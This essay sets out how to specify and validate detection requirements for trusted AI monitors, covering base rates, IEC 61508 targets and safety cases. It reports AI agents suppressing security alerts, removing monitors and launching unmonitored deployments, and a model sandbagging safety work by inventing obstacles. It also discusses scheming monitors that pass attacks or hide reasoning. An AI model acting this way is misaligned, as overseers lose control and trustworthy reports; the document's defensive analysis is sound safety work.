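# Specifying and validating detection requirements for trusted AI monitors

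## What a trusted monitor does and how its detection is measured

A trusted monitor is an AI model that reads the work of another, usually more capable AI model (the monitored model) and flags suspected attacks for review. Developers use trusted monitors on agents, which are AI models that carry out long tasks on their own by writing code, running commands and operating other software. The developer does not assume that the monitored model is safe, because it might be scheming, which means pursuing a hidden goal while appearing to comply. A run is one complete piece of the monitored model's work, including every step, and an attack is a run in which the model deliberately tries to cause a harm that the developer named beforehand. "Trusted" means only that the developer has judged, on separate evidence, that the monitor itself does not scheme. The monitor may still be poor at catching attacks,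 so the developer needs a detection requirement, which is a testable statement of what the monitor must flag, how many false alarms it may raise, and against which attacker and under which conditions it must meet these limits.

Developers use a model as the monitor because there is too much for people to read. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) treats a possibly misaligned model much like an untrusted insider, using access controls, logs and audits. It adds that AI monitors can work at the necessary scale while keeping a flexibility that used to require manual review. The second key update of the *International AI Safety Report 2025* also calls it a key safeguard to watch AI systems for signs of risky behaviour and step in before harm occurs.

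The monitor is often weaker than the model it monitors. A weaker model is cheaper to run, which matters because the monitor has to read everything the monitored model does. A developer can also more easily argue that a weaker model could not scheme without somebody noticing. To reproduce this situation, *Back to Basics* (Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2026) used six cheap monitors that were markedly weaker than the agent they watched. In practice the gap can be narrower. According to a blog commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic used Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8 to monitor internal traffic when its flagship model was Claude Mythos 5. A developer can also stack monitors, so that a cheap one reads everything and passes the most suspicious or unclear cases to a more expensive one.

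### What follows a flag

Systems respond to flags in different ways. The technical report *Safety Cases* (2024) distinguishes runtime filtering, which blocks an action before it executes, from catch-and-contain, which lets the system act and shuts it down after a person or an automated system identifies a bad action. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a runtime filter for the company's cybersecurity evaluations. When a model tries to break out of the test environment or unexpectedly gains internet access, a classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a human.

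OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a gentler arrangement, in which the monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who reviews what the model was doing and lets it continue if the alarm was false. The monitor reads the whole run as it unfolds, because each step can look acceptable while the sequence leads to something nobody would have approved. For the same reason, the natural unit for counting detections is the run, not the single action.

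Other monitoring happens after the fact. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* summarises a system in which two monitors read samples of internal traffic, a second stage filters out false positives, and about 50 runs a week go to researchers for manual review. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic wrote that staff weigh various factors when deciding whether to investigate a strange run, and that they are less likely to pursue failures that are rare and have no clear path to catastrophe. It had not evaluated how well these investigations catch a misaligned model, though it expected them to catch blatant cases.

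So an attack can still go uncaught after a monitor flags it. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that human reviewers had dismissed some correct flags as false positives. Those flags concerned flawed training environments, not agent runs, but there is no obvious reason reviewers couldn't make the same mistake with runs.

### The example and its table of counts

From here on, we use a single example with invented figures. A company's agents complete 200,000 runs a day, and its reviewers can examine 200 of them, which is the company's audit budget. That is 0.1% of all runs, and nearly all runs are harmless, so the monitor can flag at most about 0.1% of harmless runs before the reviewers fall behind. If a second model filters the first model's flags, the two together count as the monitor, and only the runs that reach a person count as flagged.

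For each run, the monitor returns a suspicion score, which is higher the more the run looks like an attack. The company picks a threshold, and the monitor flags every run that scores above it. A monitor can therefore describe a harmful act correctly but still miss it by scoring the run too low.

Suppose now that one run in a million is an attack and that the monitor flags 90% of attacks. An attack then comes along every five days on average. Over fifty days the company has ten million runs and its reviewers can read 10,000, so the counts come out as follows:

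| Over 50 days | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Attacks | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Harmless runs | 9,991 | 9,989,999 | 9,999,990 |
| All runs | 10,000 | 9,990,000 | 10,000,000 |

Recall is the share of attacks that the monitor flags. In the first row alone, that is 9 out of 10, or 90%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless runs that the monitor flags. In the second row alone, that is 9,991 out of 9,999,990, or just under 0.1%. Precision is the share of flags that are attacks. In the first column, that is 9 out of 10,000, or 0.09%, so the reviewers see about 1,100 false alarms for each real attack.

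Accuracy, the share of all runs that a monitor sorts correctly, is useless here. The monitor in the table sorts 99.90% of runs correctly, while a monitor that never flags anything would score 99.9999%.

### Rarity and the base-rate argument

A monitor with 90% recall and a false-positive rate of one in a thousand sounds good, and yet almost every alarm it raises is false. Nothing is wrong with the monitor. Harmless runs outnumber attacks a million to one, so a tiny share of the harmless runs is still far more than nearly all of the attacks. If p is the share of runs that are attacks, R the recall and F the false-positive rate, Bayes' theorem gives

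precision = pR / (pR + (1 − p)F).

With p at one in a million, the second term in the denominator swamps the first unless F is tiny as well.

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) made the same argument about software that watches computer systems for break-ins. The base-rate fallacy is judging a test by its accuracy while ignoring how rare the condition is. In the paper's first example, a medical test is right 99% of the time for both sick and healthy people, and one person in 10,000 has the disease. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill.

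Axelsson then imagined a small computer installation that writes a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each of which leaves traces in ten records, so that 2 records in 100,000 belong to an intrusion. Even a detector that misses nothing needs a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be genuine. If it catches only 70% of intrusions at that false-alarm rate, the genuine share falls to about 58%. If the false-alarm rate rises to 1 in 1,000, only about 2% of alarms are genuine, even if the detector misses nothing. Axelsson concluded that such a system is limited by how well it suppresses false alarms, and that one should judge the false-alarm rate against the expected number of intrusions.

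He acknowledged that his inputs were assumptions. His view that operators lose faith in an alarm when half its warnings are false was based on studies of power stations, mills and ships, because nobody had run the experiment in computer security. The arithmetic does not depend on any of that, and it also applies to the invented company. Raising recall from 90% to 100% would only cut the number of false alarms per caught attack from about 1,100 to about 1,000. Cutting the false-positive rate tenfold instead would reduce that number to about 110. For half of the flags to be real attacks, the monitor could raise only about one false alarm per 1.1 million harmless runs.

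Such a monitor is still useful. If the reviewers picked their 200 runs a day at random, they would read 0.1% of the attacks, or about one every 5,000 days. With the monitor, they read nine attacks in ten, and a flagged run is about 900 times as likely to be an attack as a run picked at random. The risk of low precision is that reviewers stop paying attention, since they see a real attack only once every five or six days, among some 1,100 runs that only looked like one. Axelsson raised this concern, and the dismissed flags at Anthropic suggest it was justified.

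Nobody knows how rare real attacks are, but one search gives a sense of the scale. Anthropic reported a scan of roughly 481 million transcripts in an assessment of four incidents in which its models had broken into outside systems during cybersecurity tests. A first stage looked for signs of internet access and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, about 1.9%. A Claude model then reviewed the flagged transcripts, and the scan found the same four incidents, which spanned seven runs, and no others of similar severity. At 200 transcripts a day, the invented company's reviewers would have needed about 126 years to read everything the first stage flagged.

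This is not a measured attack rate, because the first stage searched for internet access, not for deliberate attacks. In those runs, Anthropic found reckless pursuit of an assigned task but no sign of goals beyond it. A scheming model might also attack far more rarely than one run in a million, or wait and then attack many times in a week. Precision depends on this unknown rate, but a developer can estimate recall from staged attacks and the false-positive rate from harmless runs without knowing how often real attacks occur. These estimates apply to live use only if the staged attacks and harmless runs resemble the real ones, but a developer can at least use them in a requirement.

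### Moving the threshold: the ROC curve

The 90% recall and 0.1% false-positive rate in the example apply at one particular threshold. If the company lowers the threshold, the monitor flags more runs, so recall and the false-positive rate each rise or stay the same. Raising it has the opposite effect. The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots recall against the false-positive rate for every possible threshold.

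A monitor that flags nothing has a recall and a false-positive rate of zero, and one that flags everything has 100% of both, which puts them at opposite corners of the plot. Flagging at random gives the straight line between these corners, so any monitor worth running has to lie above it. Axelsson points out that the curve also should not dip below the straight line joining the points for any two thresholds, because tossing a weighted coin for each run to choose between those thresholds would give better results.

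Ben-Levi and colleagues define the monitor's task in terms of this curve. They cap the false-positive rate, because human time is limited, and then look for the monitor with the highest recall under that cap. Their experiments use a 5% cap, which is reasonable for comparing monitors but would produce 10,000 flags a day at the invented company, fifty times what its reviewers can read. They also set their thresholds on 620 harmless runs, which is too few to set a threshold for a 0.1% false-positive rate, because 0.1% of 620 is less than one run.

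Researchers often summarize the curve by the area under it (AUROC), which is 0.5 for random flagging and 1 for a perfect monitor. This number can mislead when attacks are rare. A monitor that catches no attacks until its false-positive rate reaches 0.1%, and every attack beyond that point, has an AUROC of 0.999. Yet it would catch nothing within the company's audit budget, which requires a lower false-positive rate. Only the far left edge of the curve matters to the company, and a recall figure means little without the false-positive rate at which it was measured. Choosing a threshold on that edge depends on costs as well as statistics.

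### Functional safety and safety cases

Engineers in other industries have long had to write such numbers into requirements. Functional safety is the part of a system's safety that depends on a protective device working when needed. A textbook example is a sensor that detects excess pressure in a tank and closes a valve. The engineers specify what the device must do (close the valve within so many seconds once the pressure passes a set level) and how reliably it must do it, often as the largest acceptable chance that it fails when needed. They set the required reliability based on the harm a failure would cause and the other protections in place. The international standard IEC 61508 sets out this approach for electronic and programmable systems. A trusted monitor partly fits the pattern, since it must act when an attack occurs and fails if it misses the attack. The comparison is limited because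 an attacker, unlike the pressure in a tank, may well study the monitor.

Such a requirement would form part of a safety case, which *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines as an organised argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. A safety case has objectives that the system must meet, arguments that it meets them, evidence for those arguments, and a scope outside which the case does not hold. The reader assumes that the system is unsafe until the argument shows otherwise, and showing that the developer followed a procedure is not enough. Safety cases spread through industries such as petrochemicals and transport after accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s made people doubt that following design rules was sufficient. Critics object that safety cases can give false assurance, because an adequate one is very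 hard to write and review. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that they work, although practitioners mostly consider them effective. If a system relies on a trusted monitor, its safety case needs evidence that the monitor catches attacks and separate evidence that the monitor does not scheme.

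## Separating "the monitor will not scheme" from "the monitor catches attacks"

The trust claim is that the monitor, in the role the developer gives it, pursues no hidden goal and so never deliberately lets an attack through. The detection claim is that the monitor, when it tries its best, flags at least a stated share of a specified attacker's attacks while staying within a stated false-positive rate. Either claim can be true when the other is false. The trust claim is harder to test because it concerns what the monitor would do in situations that nobody has set up in a test.

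### The four combinations

Either claim can hold without the other, which gives four kinds of monitor:

| Monitor | On staged attacks | On real attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Honest and able | Flags most | Flags most |
| Honest but blind | Misses many | Misses many |
| Able but disloyal | Flags most | Passes the ones it wants to succeed |
| Disloyal and blind | Misses many | Misses many and may pass others on purpose |

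An honest and able monitor still allows some harm, through the few attacks it misses and any correct flags that reviewers dismiss.

A monitor that isn't scheming can still let attacks through because it doesn't understand them or scores them too low. *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, a post by the blogger thezvi, quotes an OpenAI report on what looks like such a failure. On safety tasks, OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra added unnecessary prerequisites, abandoned working solutions and reported obstacles that did not exist or that it had caused itself. OpenAI's monitors did not flag the behaviour as misalignment in most of these sessions, but researchers noticed it. They then gave Astra matched coding tasks, and it met about 10% of the hidden marking criteria when the task was presented as safety research and about 16% when it was presented as capabilities work. Marcus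 Williams, whom the post also quotes, said there was no evidence that Astra did this strategically, so the behaviour the monitors missed may not count as an attack.

An able but disloyal monitor is more dangerous because its test results are reassuring. The developer may relax other safeguards because measured recall is high, and the monitor can then selectively let attacks through. It could also raise false alarms to use up the audit budget. The Astra episode is a reason to take this possibility seriously, since monitoring is safety work, and a model that quietly does worse on safety research might do worse as a monitor too. But OpenAI tested coding, so applying its result to monitoring is a guess.

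A developer who measures recall will probably not rely on a monitor that is disloyal and misses attacks. But a disloyal monitor may fail tests on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. The developer might then mistake it for a weak model, conclude that it cannot scheme, and therefore trust it.

### Why evidence for one claim does not support the other

A high score on staged attacks is almost no evidence that a monitor is honest. A scheming monitor would also try to score well, since developers replace monitors that do badly. A high score is therefore about equally likely whether or not the monitor is scheming, so by Bayes' theorem it hardly changes the odds that it is. Evidence that a monitor is honest also tells us little about whether it catches attacks. For example, a spam filter from 2005 has no hidden goals, but it would miss nearly every attack by a coding agent.

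The developer still needs the trust claim to apply the detection figure to live traffic, because recall on staged attacks predicts recall in live use only if the monitor tries as hard on real attacks as on staged ones. The trust claim does not depend on the detection figure, since a monitor with low recall can still be trustworthy.

### What counts as evidence of trust

Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024), in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, set out how a developer could argue that scheming will not lead to disaster. Many of them worked at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for scheming. They break the risk into three factors:

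P(scheming causes an unacceptable outcome) = P(the AI can scheme) × P(it will scheme, if it can) × P(it causes the outcome, if it schemes).

They use the formula to organise the argument and warn that actual numbers would very likely be miscalibrated. A developer who relies on a trusted monitor has to apply the formula twice. For the monitored model, the detection claim concerns the last factor, which the monitor is meant to reduce. For the monitor itself, the trust claim is that the product of the first two factors is very small.

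The usual evidence for a small first factor is a limit on the monitor's capability. In their "scheming inability" argument, Balesni and colleagues say that to scheme, a model must be able to realise that someone with opposing goals can oversee it, and then to play along, evade the oversight or try to change the overseer's goals. They distinguish between reasoning of this kind that the model shows in its outputs, disguises there or leaves out entirely.

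A very weak monitor may be incapable of all three. But Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) reports that the organisation had already shown in 2024 that frontier models could scheme in controlled settings. The Claude models that Anthropic used as monitors in 2026 are far newer, and being weaker than the model they watch does not make them too weak to scheme. A developer with monitors like these has to make a narrower claim, for instance that the monitor cannot scheme without leaving visible signs, or that its role gives it no opportunity to scheme. Balesni and colleagues allow for such a restriction, for example when a model is barred from writing out any intermediate reasoning.

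Propensity evaluations address the second factor, whether a model that can scheme will do so. Evaluators place the model in staged situations, called honeypots, where a scheming model would have a strong incentive to reveal its goals. For a monitor, they could stage an attack that it could apparently let through without anyone finding out. A scheming model may still behave well because it recognises the honeypot. Even if it doesn't, it may decide that an opportunity isn't worth the risk of getting caught, or act on only one good opportunity in 10,000. In the last case, 1,000 honeypots would miss the scheming about 90% of the time. Letting through one attack in 10,000 at random would barely lower recall, but the concern is that a scheming monitor would choose the attack that matters most.

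Experimental evidence suggests that a model's behaviour in tests can mislead. The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure* reports that when OpenAI and Apollo trained models against scheming, deceptive behaviour fell from around 13% to 0.4%. But the models often recognised that they were being tested, and the researchers showed that this recognition lowered the rate, so it may explain part of the improvement. A commenter on the forum post *Stress testing deliberative alignment for anti scheming* called willingness to take covert actions "a very easy subset" of the overall problem. If that is right, a developer learns more when a model fails such a test than when it passes.

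Evaluators can also compare a model's risk with that of other models. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists a July 2026 assessment that found no evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than the models it was compared with. Such a finding is useful when replacing one monitor with another, but any doubt about whether the old monitor would scheme also applies to the new one.

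Training history can expose tendencies that ordinary tests miss. The essay *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an experiment in which Qi and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude on the worst training environments they could find. The model cheated on graded tasks, yet on matters unrelated to hacking, benchmarks or grading it behaved no worse than the regular model. When the researchers told it that it would be graded and made a grader clearly visible, it helped with requests it otherwise refused. An evaluator who tested it only in normal conversation would have found little wrong, but one who had the training records would have known to check how it behaved when graded.

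Balesni and colleagues nevertheless think that arguments from propensity evaluations and training can only play a supporting role in a safety case, because there is little agreement on how to make them strong. The case that a trusted monitor will not scheme therefore rests mainly on the limit on its capability.

### What counts as evidence of detection

Supporting the detection claim requires measuring the monitor's recall, at the threshold the developer will use, against attacks that match a written description of the attacker. Balesni and colleagues propose a procedure for producing this kind of evidence about safeguards in general. A blue team argues that its safeguards would hold against an AI that tried to subvert them. A red team proposes a way to defeat them and an evaluation to test it, and a judge decides whether the proposal is fair and serious enough. If the safeguards fail, the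 blue team must improve them and repeat the process. The result means little unless the red team is better at beating the safeguards than the AI would be, and Balesni and colleagues know of no reliable way to show that.

Tests of detection can't also support the claim that the monitor will not scheme, because the two claims need opposite bounds on the monitor's ability. To argue that a monitor is too weak to scheme, a developer needs an upper bound, so evaluators must elicit the best performance they can with good tools, many attempts and extra training. The detection claim needs a lower bound on how well the monitor does in its ordinary setup. If evaluators fail to bring out all of a monitor's ability, the detection estimate will be conservative, but the argument that the monitor is too weak to scheme may be wrong.

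### The price of a weaker monitor

A weaker monitor is easier to trust but usually worse at catching attacks, and its recall tends to fall as the capability gap between it and the monitored model grows. Restricting the monitor's role can create the same tradeoff. A monitor that isn't allowed to write out its reasoning has less opportunity to scheme, but it is also less able to work out the purpose of a long, confusing run.

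Suppose the invented company can choose between two monitors with the same false-positive rate. The weaker one is certainly honest and flags 70% of attacks. The stronger one flags 90% when it is honest, but with probability q it is disloyal and lets every real attack through. The stronger monitor's expected recall is 90% × (1 − q), which is higher than 70% if q is below about 22%.

The average doesn't show how differently the monitors fail. With q at 5%, a single attack gets past the stronger monitor 14.5% of the time and past the weak one 30% of the time, so the company should prefer the stronger monitor if one attack is enough for a catastrophe. Now suppose the harm requires ten attacks that all go unflagged. If the weak monitor's misses are independent, it is far better, because it misses all ten only about six times in a million. The stronger monitor has at least a 5% chance of missing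 all ten, since it misses every attack if it is disloyal.

Real choices are less clear than this example because nobody can estimate q reliably, and misses are not independent if the monitored model keeps exploiting the same blind spot. The example still shows that "we picked the weaker model to be safe" is an incomplete argument, because it leaves out the additional attacks that the company will miss. A developer who swaps in a weaker monitor, or restricts the existing one, needs to measure recall again at the new threshold, because the old figure was measured on a different monitor or configuration. Engineers who practise tool qualification, which means showing that a checking tool is reliable enough for a particular use, would not reuse the old figure either.

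### Stronger monitors

Developers have practical reasons to use stronger models as monitors. monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026) write in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* that AI monitors have become the main oversight of agents that developers use internally, and that these monitors are often built from the developers' own internal models. A stronger monitor is more likely to understand what a capable agent is doing, but it is also more likely to be able to scheme and to know when it is being tested.

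OpenAI's recent models illustrate the second problem. According to OpenAI's safety report, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations. But it showed more signs of recognizing that it was being evaluated, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Its similar scores are therefore weaker evidence of alignment than the older model's. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* had already called the field unprepared for evaluation-aware models with opaque reasoning. A developer that used such a model as a monitor would probably gain recall but lose much of its evidence that the monitor can be trusted.

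How much a developer must trust a strong model depends on how it is combined with a weaker, trusted monitor. If the strong model can only add flags, a disloyal one can waste reviewers' time but cannot remove the weaker monitor's flags. With a fixed audit budget, its false alarms could still crowd real attacks out of review. If the strong model instead filters the weaker monitor's flags, it can discard any of them, so the developer needs the full trust claim for the strong model as well. Filtering is attractive because it cuts false alarms, so developers can easily introduce this dependence without noticing.

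### Where frontier safety cases fall short

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) compares safety cases for frontier AI with safety assurance, the discipline that justifies confidence in systems such as aircraft and nuclear plants. It criticizes some AI safety cases for placing evidence directly beneath a claim, with no argument to connect them. In a published example, the claim is that a system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack. A claim that "the monitor catches attacks", supported only by a recall figure from staged attacks, would have the same gap. The developer would still have to explain why the staged attacks resemble real ones and why the monitor would behave the same way on both.

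They also object that these cases justify a system after the developer has built it. They argue that aircraft are safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout development, and that test planes not crashing is only part of the argument for their safety. By that reasoning, a monitor's training history would be central to the claim that it can be trusted, whereas Balesni and colleagues give it a supporting role. I think the aircraft comparison assumes knowledge that AI developers lack. Aircraft engineers know a good deal about which design choices prevent which failures, but nobody has established which training choices prevent scheming. Developers should record their training choices from the start, but for now that record alone cannot justify trusting the monitor.

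Feakins and colleagues also criticize proposals to split a safety case into components, such as a separate case for the first stage of training, because decisions at one stage affect the others. The same objection could apply to separating trust from detection. If one team argued for trust and another for detection, the trust team might choose a weaker monitor while the detection team kept quoting the old monitor's recall. The claims and their evidence should be separate, but they belong in one safety case, so that both claims are reviewed again whenever the monitor changes.

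### Apollo's four claims at OpenAI

A current assessment shows how easily the two claims can blur. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced on 16 November that six of its staff would work inside OpenAI for four months. They are looking for subversion, by which Apollo means attempts by a model to undermine its own or its successors' alignment or control mechanisms. In OpenAI's wording, which thezvi quotes in a post on the agreements, Apollo will assess four claims:

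1. Training did not incentivize subversion.
2. Strong evaluations and red teaming do not elicit subversion.
3. Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
4. Reasoning behind subversion would be detectable.

The first three concern behaviour and the last concerns detectability, but all four are about the monitored models. Even a wholly favourable report would therefore not settle the trust claim that OpenAI's monitors are themselves free of scheming.

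It would not settle the detection claim either. The last claim in Apollo Research's original October list was that subversive reasoning "would be detected". The November version requires only that such reasoning be detectable, which could be true even if no monitor read it or the monitor scored it too low. However, OpenAI also describes the aim as finding out whether its safeguards would detect such behaviour, so Apollo may go further than the claim's wording requires. The claim about internal use also depends on detection. If the monitors have flagged no attempts at subversion, that is reassuring only to the extent that their recall and coverage are high.

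The assessors also work under restrictions. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points out that OpenAI can withhold information for security or intellectual-property reasons and chooses which staff Apollo may speak to. Apollo can say publicly how these limits affected its conclusions. OpenAI has also preliminarily agreed to a broader assessment of its monitors by METR, another evaluation organisation, but thezvi reported in late November that the two had yet to agree on its scope.

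Three days after Apollo's announcement, monika_j and Hobbhahn proposed separate claims about the monitors themselves, including that they cover all internal uses, that they would detect a rogue deployment if one occurred, and that they are trusted. This is close to the division used here, but adds a claim about coverage, which concerns runs that might never reach a monitor.

### A claim tree

The tree below separates trust from detection and lists the assumptions they share. Because they share assumptions, the branches are not independent layers of protection. For example, if the monitor behaves differently when it recognises a test, neither the honeypot results nor the measured recall applies to live use.

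- Overall claim: when an attack reaches the monitor, the monitor flags it at least as often as the requirement demands. (Coverage needs its own argument.)
  - Trust: the monitor does not scheme in this role.
    - It cannot scheme here without leaving visible signs. Evidence: capability evaluations that bring out its full ability.
    - It does not let attacks pass when it has the chance. Evidence: propensity evaluations.
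    - Its training did not reward scheming. Evidence: training records.
  - Detection: doing its honest best, the monitor catches enough attacks.
    - The staged attacks match the attacker specification. Evidence: a comparison of the two, and the red team's record.
    - Recall is high enough at the working threshold. Evidence: results on those attacks.
    - The false-positive rate stays within its limit. Evidence: results on ordinary harmless runs.
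  - Assumptions that both branches share:
    - The monitor in use has the same weights, instructions and settings as the one in the tests.
    - The monitor behaves the same way whether or not it recognises a test.
    - Nobody, including the monitored model, has tampered with the monitor or the test records.

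## Deriving the required recall from the risk that can be tolerated

A recall of 90% may be enough for one use of a monitor and far too low for another, so a developer has to derive the required recall from the harm it is willing to accept. IEC 61508 offers a method for doing this. Much of it applies to monitors, but the method assumes that the dangerous event is an accident.

### How IEC 61508 sets a target

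In *System Reliability Theory*, Rausand calls the required reliability of a protective device its safety integrity requirement. A monitor's required recall is one such requirement.

For a device that seldom has to act, engineers express safety integrity as the average probability of failure on demand (PFD). A demand is an occasion on which the device has to act, and the PFD is the chance that it doesn't. Omron's *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is Determined?* gives the formula for the target:

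PFD = h / d,

where d is the number of demands a year and h is the number of harmful events a year that the plant's owner can tolerate. Suppose the pressure gets too high once every two years and the owner can tolerate one burst tank every 200 years. Then d is 0.5 and h is 0.005, so the valve may fail on at most one demand in a hundred.

The standard sorts these targets into four safety integrity levels (SILs), which the risk engineer Olivier Iddir describes as order-of-magnitude bands of risk reduction. For devices that seldom have to act, the bands are:

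| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Risk reduction factor | Share of demands met |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 | 90% to 99% |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 | 99% to 99.9% |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 | 99.9% to 99.99% |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 | 99.99% to 99.999% |

The risk reduction factor, 1 / PFD, is how many times rarer the device makes the harm. GE Vernova, which sells software for these calculations, uses the term this way, but Omron uses it for h / d, so the definition used in a given document is worth checking.

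A monitor with 90% recall misses one attack in ten. That is a PFD of 0.1, just outside the lowest band, since SIL 1 requires less than 0.1. So a recall that would look good in a research paper is about the minimum an engineer would ask of a protective device. A monitor with 95% recall meets the numerical limit for SIL 1, but a developer still shouldn't advertise it as "SIL 1", because each level also sets rules for how engineers design, check and maintain the device.

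The formula doesn't specify what h should be. According to Ladkin (2008), Britain's safety regulator uses the standard to judge whether a system has reduced risk "as low as reasonably practicable", which English law requires. By that test, an owner who has met a numerical target must still make further improvements that would cost little. Part 5 of the standard, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010), offers both quantitative and qualitative methods for determining the level, and the choice depends on the industry and the circumstances.

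At the invented company, one run in a million is an attack, which makes 73 attacks a year. Suppose access controls and backups limit the damage from most of them, and the company decides it can tolerate about seven unstopped attacks a year. It then has to stop about 90%. If it could tolerate only one a year, it would have to stop 98.6%, and if it could tolerate only one every ten years, it would have to stop 99.86%.

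Strictly speaking, 73 demands a year is too many for this table, which IEC 61508 uses only for devices that face at most one demand a year. For devices that face more, the standard limits the number of dangerous failures per hour. A broken valve stays broken until somebody repairs it, so if demands come often, nearly every breakdown leads to harm, and the risk depends on how often the valve breaks. A monitor that misses one attack, however, may well catch the next one. The share of attacks missed is therefore a sensible measure for a monitor however often attacks come.

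### From interception to recall

The 90% target applies to everything the company does to stop attacks, and the monitor is only one part of that. The run has to reach a working monitor, the monitor has to flag it, a reviewer has to recognise that the flag is correct, and somebody has to act before the harm is done. So

interception = coverage × recall × correct review × timely response.

Each factor applies only to the attacks that reached its stage. Recall, for example, is the fraction of attacks reaching the monitor that it flags.

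Suppose that 98% of attacks reach the monitor, reviewers uphold 95% of correct flags, and the company responds in time to 97% of the attacks they confirm. The product of these rates is 0.903. The monitor therefore needs a recall of 0.90 / 0.903, or about 99.7%, for the company to intercept 90% of attacks, and about 89% for it to intercept 80%. Even with a perfect monitor, the company would intercept only 90.3% of attacks, so it cannot meet the stricter target of one unstopped attack a year until it improves something other than the monitor.

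With the 90% recall from the earlier example, the company would intercept 81% of attacks and let about 14 a year through, twice as many as it can tolerate. It would probably do better by improving review than by trying to eliminate nearly all of the monitor's misses. If reviewers upheld 99% of correct flags instead of 95%, the required recall would fall from 99.7% to 95.6%, and the monitor could miss about thirteen times as many attacks.

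Two recent proposals would let outsiders examine these factors separately. In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) recommend that independent evaluators working inside a company check whether its monitors cover the agent activity that matters and reliably flag harmful behaviour, and whether staff escalate and review the flags properly. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* asks companies to publish the share of model outputs they monitor, the share of staged attacks that reach human review, the share of those that reviewers escalate, and the delay between an attack and its detection. These are close to the four factors in the formula, although a company can only turn the delay into a response figure once it knows how fast the harm happens.

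GovAI also points out that Anthropic has reported how often its monitors flag staged attacks, but not how many of those attacks would get through the later filters to a person. Those filters could drop many of them. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) calculates from Anthropic's disclosures that the company's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, so the 50 or so that people review are about one in 2,000. If the later filters dropped half of the real attacks flagged at the first stage, a recall of 90% at that stage would fall to 45% by the time a person looked. For this reason, a run counts as flagged here only if it reaches a person.

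The invented company's audit budget of 0.1% of runs is high compared with the review rates inferred for two real companies. In the same paper, Pistillo and colleagues infer that OpenAI escalated between 0.001% and 0.01% of its internal coding runs for review, and that people at Anthropic review about 0.0001% of agent activity or less. They also warn that the volume and speed of AI output push reviewers towards rubber-stamping it or handing the review to more AI agents. A company therefore can't assume that reviewers will still be right 95% of the time if it doubles the number of flags they read.

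Whether a response is timely depends on how quickly the harm occurs. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) sets a target of issuing an alert within 30 minutes of the monitoring system surfacing concerning activity. For the most serious alerts, responders should pause the activity if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. These are targets, not measured results, and even if responders meet them, a dangerous run could continue for about an hour after the system first detects it. That is fast enough to stop an agent that is slowly corrupting a research project, but an agent can delete a database in seconds. For harms that fast, the timely-response factor is close to zero unless the monitor can block the action.

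### Coverage is not a constant

Coverage seems the easiest of the four factors to measure, because a company only has to count the runs that reach a monitor, but the result depends on which runs it includes. In March 2026 OpenAI said it monitored 99.9% of its internal coding traffic, and that the rest came mainly from bespoke or local setups. That traffic did not include the evaluations from which its models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. OpenAI's monitors did not run on those evaluations, according to its *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

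Such gaps are partly due to cost. OpenAI estimated that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of running the models being watched. Before August, it concentrated its monitoring on internal deployments and on the training of its most advanced models, which it considered the riskiest work. In August it extended the monitoring requirement to all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools, and to all tool use by the stronger Astra.

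An average can hide a gap like this. Suppose 190,000 of the invented company's daily runs are coding work with 99.9% coverage, and the other 10,000 are evaluations with no coverage. Overall coverage is about 95%, but the company would intercept no attacks during evaluations. It needs a coverage figure for each kind of work, and it should worry most about the kinds in which an attack could do the most damage.

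Agents can also reduce coverage themselves. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that during routine coding tasks, one agent had suppressed security alerts and another had removed a monitor (The Straits Times, *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*). In the formula, removing a monitor reduces coverage to zero for the affected runs. Suppressing alerts leaves coverage and the monitor's scores unchanged, but interception is also zero because nobody reviews the flags or responds to them. OpenAI had no satisfying explanation for the behaviour and was testing whether its models tend to avoid being monitored.

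Help Net Security's *OpenAI's coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026) adds that OpenAI had seen several monitored agents launch new deployments with monitoring turned off. A company that calculates coverage from its monitors' logs would miss these deployments, because they never appear there. It has to compare those logs with an independent record of what is running, such as its computing cluster's records.

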